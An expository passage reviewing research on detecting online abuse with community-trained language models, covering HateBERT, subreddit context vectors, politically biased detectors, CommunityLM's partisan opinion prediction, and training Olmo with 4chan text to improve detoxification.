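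Newer work on German has more data. *Detecting Sexism in German Online Newspaper Comments* (2024) describes GERMS-AT, a set of about 8,000 comments from an Austrian newspaper that people annotated for sexism.

### Growing word lists from a forum's model

Community models can also help with the oldest way of finding abuse, searching for words on a list. A researcher starts with a few known slurs, adds their nearest neighbours in the forum's model, removes the irrelevant ones by hand and repeats the process. Elsafoury and colleagues suggest using social media vectors this way to collect posts for future datasets. The method can find new terms quickly. In Tahmasbi and colleagues' weekly models of /pol/, "batsoup" and "biolab" appeared near "chinese" before any published lexicon could have included them.

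Word lists still miss most of the text on hostile forums. For *HateBERT*, Caselli, Basile and colleagues (2021) collected 1.49 million messages from subreddits that Reddit had banned for offensive, abusive or hateful content. Only 260,815 (17%) contained a word from a list of strongly offensive terms. Some of the other 83% are still harmful. Elsafoury and colleagues found abuse without profanity among the posts in their own datasets that contained no Hurtlex words.

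Word lists also catch harmless posts, especially if they include ordinary words for the groups a forum attacks. In a study by Zannettou and colleagues, one researcher judged 42% of a sample of /pol/ posts containing "jew" to be hateful, so a filter for that word alone would be wrong about more than half of the posts it flagged.

### HateBERT

Caselli and colleagues collected messages from the banned subreddits to train a contextual model. Earlier work on polarised embeddings, some of it by Caselli, had used static vectors. Training a contextual model from scratch takes far more text than the banned subreddits contain, so the team continued training the published BERT model to fill in blanks in sentences, using 43 million words from those subreddits. This took 18 days on one graphics processor.

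When completing the sentence "Women are ___", BERT ranked "excluded", "encouraged" and "included" highest. HateBERT's top three words all meant "stupid", and it gave the first a probability of 0.188.

They then trained each model on labelled tweets and tested it on three datasets that define abuse with increasing strictness. The scores are macro F1, averaged over five runs.

| Dataset | What counts as abuse | BERT | HateBERT | Best earlier result |
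|---|---|---|---|---|
| OffensEval 2019 | Any profanity or targeted offence | 0.803 | 0.809 | 0.829 |
| AbusEval | Insults aimed at a person or group | 0.727 | 0.765 | 0.716 |
| HatEval | Hate speech against migrants or women | 0.480 | 0.516 | 0.651 |

HateBERT scored higher every time, but its gain on OffensEval was smaller than the variation between runs. Its gain on AbusEval was the clearest, at about five times that variation.

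The low scores on HatEval are hard to interpret without the F1 scores for each class. HateBERT's F1 score was 0.645 for hateful tweets, which implies a score of about 0.39 for non-hateful ones. Labelling every tweet as hateful would have scored 0.589 on the hateful class. A moderator using this detector would have to check many non-hateful tweets that it had flagged.

HateBERT transferred to new datasets better than BERT only in some cases. After training on OffensEval, it scored 0.750 on AbusEval, compared with BERT's 0.726. After training on HatEval, it did worse than BERT on both other datasets and caught only 18% of the offensive tweets in OffensEval. Caselli and colleagues attribute this to HatEval's labels, which count every insult to anyone other than migrants and women as harmless, so a detector trained on them learns to ignore most abuse.

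Caselli and colleagues call HateBERT intrinsically biased and recommend human supervision. The model leans towards r/fatpeoplehate, a large subreddit devoted to insulting fat people. They have since gathered about 1.3 million more messages to balance the corpus. Their scores are averaged over all tweets, so they do not show whether HateBERT makes more mistakes about some groups than others.

Training a detector on several sources at once can also help it cope with new data. Scimex's *Right-leaning political figures fuel online hate* describes a detector trained on eight labelled datasets, including posts from Gab and the neo-Nazi forum Stormfront. Its makers then ran it on 300,000 tweets by 15 American public figures.

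### Telling the detector where a post came from

HateBERT pools text from all the banned subreddits, although the same slur can be an attack in one forum and a friendly greeting in another. *Enriching Abusive Language Detection with Community Context* (2022) addresses this by giving the detector a vector for the subreddit along with the post. These vectors, made with GloVe, place similar subreddits close together. For example, r/gaybros lies near r/askgaybros, r/gay and r/gaymers, while r/GenderCritical lies among anti-trans subreddits and r/MGTOW among misogynist ones.

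Adding this information to a BERT detector raised its overall scores only slightly, from about 0.886 to 0.893, but it could matter more for posts that depend on community context, such as those in which gay men use a slur for themselves. A detector that uses a forum's word vectors applies that forum's usage to everyone, whereas one with a subreddit vector can learn that a word means one thing on r/gaybros and another elsewhere. The subreddit vector may also make the detector too lenient towards abuse in friendly communities, or too strict with harmless posts in hostile ones.

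### Partisan text and whose abuse gets caught

In *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) tested whether ordinary political text changes a hate speech detector, as text from extreme sources such as banned subreddits and /pol/ does. They continued training RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT, on separate, similarly sized corpora of left-leaning and right-leaning news and subreddits. They had first used a hate speech classifier to remove potentially hateful text, so any difference between the detectors should come from political content rather than slurs.

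The training changed the models' answers to political questions. Feng and colleagues had each model complete "I ___ with this statement" for each of the 62 statements in the political compass test. On the social scale, which runs from −10 (liberal) to 10 (conservative), training on left-leaning Reddit text moved RoBERTa's score from 2.97 to −3.03. Most other shifts were small.

Feng and colleagues then trained all the models on the same labelled hate speech, which Yoder, Ng and colleagues had sorted by the group under attack. In *How Hate Speech Varies by Target Identity*, Yoder and colleagues found that detectors trained on hate against some groups do poorly on hate against others, so an overall score can hide large differences. The table shows scores for hate speech against each group, with the highest in each row in bold.

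| Group under attack | News, left | Reddit, left | News, right | Reddit, right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black people | **89.93** | 89.84 | 88.81 | 88.03 |
| Muslims | **89.98** | 89.90 | 88.68 | 89.26 |
| LGBTQ+ people | **90.19** | 89.96 | 88.91 | 88.43 |
| Jews | **89.85** | 89.50 | 89.74 | 89.00 |
| Asian people | **91.55** | 90.66 | 90.62 | 89.72 |
| Latino people | **91.28** | 91.15 | 89.97 | 89.31 |
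| Women | 86.81 | **87.42** | 86.44 | 86.03 |
| Christians | 87.82 | 87.65 | **89.62** | 87.65 |
| Men | 85.63 | 86.20 | **86.93** | 83.69 |
| White people | 86.22 | 85.13 | 86.35 | **86.86** |

The best detector was left-leaning for the first seven groups, and right-leaning for Christians, men and white people. Feng and colleagues conclude that models are more sensitive to hate speech from the other side of politics. In one of their examples, both right-leaning detectors missed a post complaining about "race mixing with asians". In another, both left-leaning detectors missed a joke about priests abusing children, which the dataset labels as hate speech against Christians.

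The right-leaning Reddit model is a worse detector, which is a simpler explanation for part of the pattern. It has the lowest or joint-lowest score on eight of the ten groups, including men. Its overall F1 score was 80.19, compared with 81.15 for RoBERTa without the extra training and 81.77 for the left-leaning Reddit model. The right-leaning news model is stronger evidence of a political effect, because it is clearly worse than the left-leaning news model on most minority groups and better on Christians and men.

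The gaps between the best and worst detectors are also small, at about 1 to 3 points, and the overall scores vary by up to 0.8 points between runs of the same detector. A platform would probably lose more accuracy from poor labels than from its choice among these corpora. But errors that consistently favour one group are still a fairness problem when a detector processes millions of posts.

The same models also checked political claims for misinformation. The left-leaning ones were stricter with right-wing outlets and more lenient with outlets such as CNN, and the right-leaning ones did the opposite. Here too the right-leaning Reddit model was the weakest overall, with a balanced accuracy of 86.0%, compared with 88.8% for plain RoBERTa.

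Feng and colleagues suggest combining detectors with different political leanings. Their combination reached an F1 score of 83.57 on the hate speech data, better than any single model. But they compared it only with single models, and combining several versions of almost any classifier tends to improve performance. Comparing theirs with a combination of four politically neutral versions would show whether the mixture of views helps.

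### Predicting what each party's supporters think

A community-trained model can classify opinions as well as posts. *CommunityLM* (Jiang, Beeferman and colleagues, 2022) used one to predict which American party's supporters view a public figure or group more favorably.

1. Find Twitter users who follow politicians from only one party, at least six for Democrats and at least two for Republicans.
2. Collect 4.7 million tweets from each side, written between January 2019 and 10 April 2020.
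3. Continue training a separate copy of GPT-2, an early text-generating model, on each side's tweets.
4. Have each copy complete a phrase such as "Joe Biden is the" 1,000 times.
5. Score the completions with a sentiment classifier, average them, and predict that the side with the higher average likes the person more.

They compared the predictions with an American National Election Studies survey from 10 to 18 April 2020. In it, 3,080 adults rated 16 public figures and 14 groups, such as feminists, labour unions and big business. Democrats rated 21 of the 30 higher than Republicans did.

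| Method | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Which side mentions the name more often | 53.3% |
| GPT-2 without the tweets, asked to answer as a Democrat or Republican | 77.3% |
| GPT-3 Curie, a larger model, asked the same | 93.3% |
| Average sentiment of real tweets containing the surname or group name | 93.3% |
| GPT-2 trained on each side's tweets | 97.3% |

The percentages come from only 30 items, so the partisan models beat the real tweets by about one item. Accuracy also depended on the wording of the phrase, falling to 84.7% when the models completed only the name. Jiang and colleagues found that about two thirds of the completions appeared word for word in the training tweets (65% for the Republican model and 70% for the Democratic one), so the method is largely an indirect search of the tweets. Unlike a direct search for "Joe Biden", though, it connects different names for the same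 person and doesn't miss tweets that say only "Biden".

The sentiment classifier may add its own associations. If it rates a name more negatively than it should, both parties' scores for that person fall, so the error largely cancels when comparing the parties. The error remains when Jiang and colleagues rank public figures within one party. Andrew Yang did well in both parties' rankings, which Jiang and colleagues attribute to the kind of people who use Twitter.

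After "Dr. Fauci is a", the Democratic model's most likely word was "hero" (10.4%), while the Republican model's were "liar" (3.0%) and "joke" (2.7%), with "hero" third at 2.1%. This output is easier to interpret than the list of nearest neighbours of "fauci" that a static model of each side's tweets would have given.

### Adding 4chan text to a language model

BERT-style detectors are trained on a community's text after general training. Companies that train larger language models have to decide whether to leave toxic text out of general training itself, and many filter it out. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, tested whether filtering is a mistake, using the archive of /pol/ posts that Papasavva and colleagues published.

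Researchers trained versions of Olmo-1B, a small language model, on about 20 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of filtered web text, plus 4chan posts that made up 0% to 25% of the total. They kept the amount of filtered text the same, so any effect came from the added posts. Models trained with more 4chan text were consistently better at recognising toxic statements, but they also wrote more toxic text.

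Li and colleagues explain the first effect with the geometry of the model's internal vectors. A language model represents a concept such as toxicity as a direction in its vector space, and it has far more concepts than dimensions, so the directions overlap. They measure a concept's entanglement as the largest absolute cosine between its direction *v*ᵢ and any other concept's direction:

entanglement = max |*v*ᵢ · *v*ⱼ| over all other concepts *j*

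If the direction for toxicity had a cosine of 0.9 with the direction for discussing religion, pushing the model away from toxicity would push it away from religion almost as much. In a toy model with 12 features and four dimensions, the features that were rare in training were the most entangled, and adding examples of them reduced the entanglement. The researchers expected the same pattern for toxicity in a model that had seen almost no toxic text.

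Tests on the real models support the idea only modestly. Simple classifiers trained on the activations of each attention head (a part of the model that combines information from different words) were on average about one percentage point more accurate for the model trained with 25% 4chan text than for the clean one. More of that model's heads also produced highly accurate classifiers.

Those heads matter because a technique called steering adjusts 30 of them while the model is writing, to push the text away from toxicity. The table compares clean models with those trained on 10% 4chan text. Perspective API, a widely used service that rates toxicity, scored the output from 0 to 100 on two sets of prompts. Loss measures how badly the model predicts ordinary web text.

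| Training text and treatment | Toxicity, Toxigen prompts | Toxicity, RealToxicityPrompts | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, no steering | 41.40 | 31.15 | 2.60 |
| 10% 4chan, no steering | 49.50 | 46.08 | 2.62 |
| Clean, weak steering | 36.30 | 24.83 | 2.63 |
| 10% 4chan, weak steering | 16.25 | 20.09 | 2.65 |
| Clean, medium steering | 28.31 | 20.41 | 2.72 |
| Clean, strong steering | 19.82 | 13.33 | 2.88 |
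| 10% 4chan, strong steering | 2.63 | 7.11 | 3.23 |

The 4chan model was more toxic than the clean model before steering but less toxic after it. The fairest comparison is between the 4chan model with weak steering and the clean model with medium steering, because the 4chan model is better on all three measures. Strong steering gives the lowest toxicity scores but also damages the model's language most.

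Other methods also worked better on the model trained with 10% 4chan text. Direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to prefer some answers over others, lowered the Toxigen score to 38.86 in the clean model and 27.45 in the 4chan model. The gain was much smaller with ordinary fine-tuning on good examples, from 39.27 to 37.62. Steering also made the 4chan model harder to trick into harmful answers, with attacks succeeding 38.5% of the time against 46% for the clean model.

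The benefit shrank above 10%, and Li and colleagues advise developers to find the right amount by experiment. The result comes from one small model and one forum. The benefit also depends on applying the treatment, because the untreated model is more toxic. Perspective API rates how offensive a text sounds, so these scores do not show whether 4chan's stereotypes survive in polite sentences.

### Large language models as moderators

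Recent work on moderation rarely uses static word vectors. Researchers mostly test large language models, which read a post together with written instructions and decide whether it breaks the rules. Developers now choose the community text when they assemble a model's training data, and this choice is harder to see because they rarely publish how much of a forum they included or how they filtered it.

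These models can also treat speakers differently. Malik, Sharma and colleagues (2025) describe them as brittle and biased against marginalised communities and dialects. They measured how often a model's classification of a post changes when they add a phrase revealing the speaker's linguistic identity or rewrite the post with features of a dialect. This tests for the kind of error older toxicity detectors made when they rated tweets in African-American English as more offensive, and it works on any moderation system, regardless of its training text.
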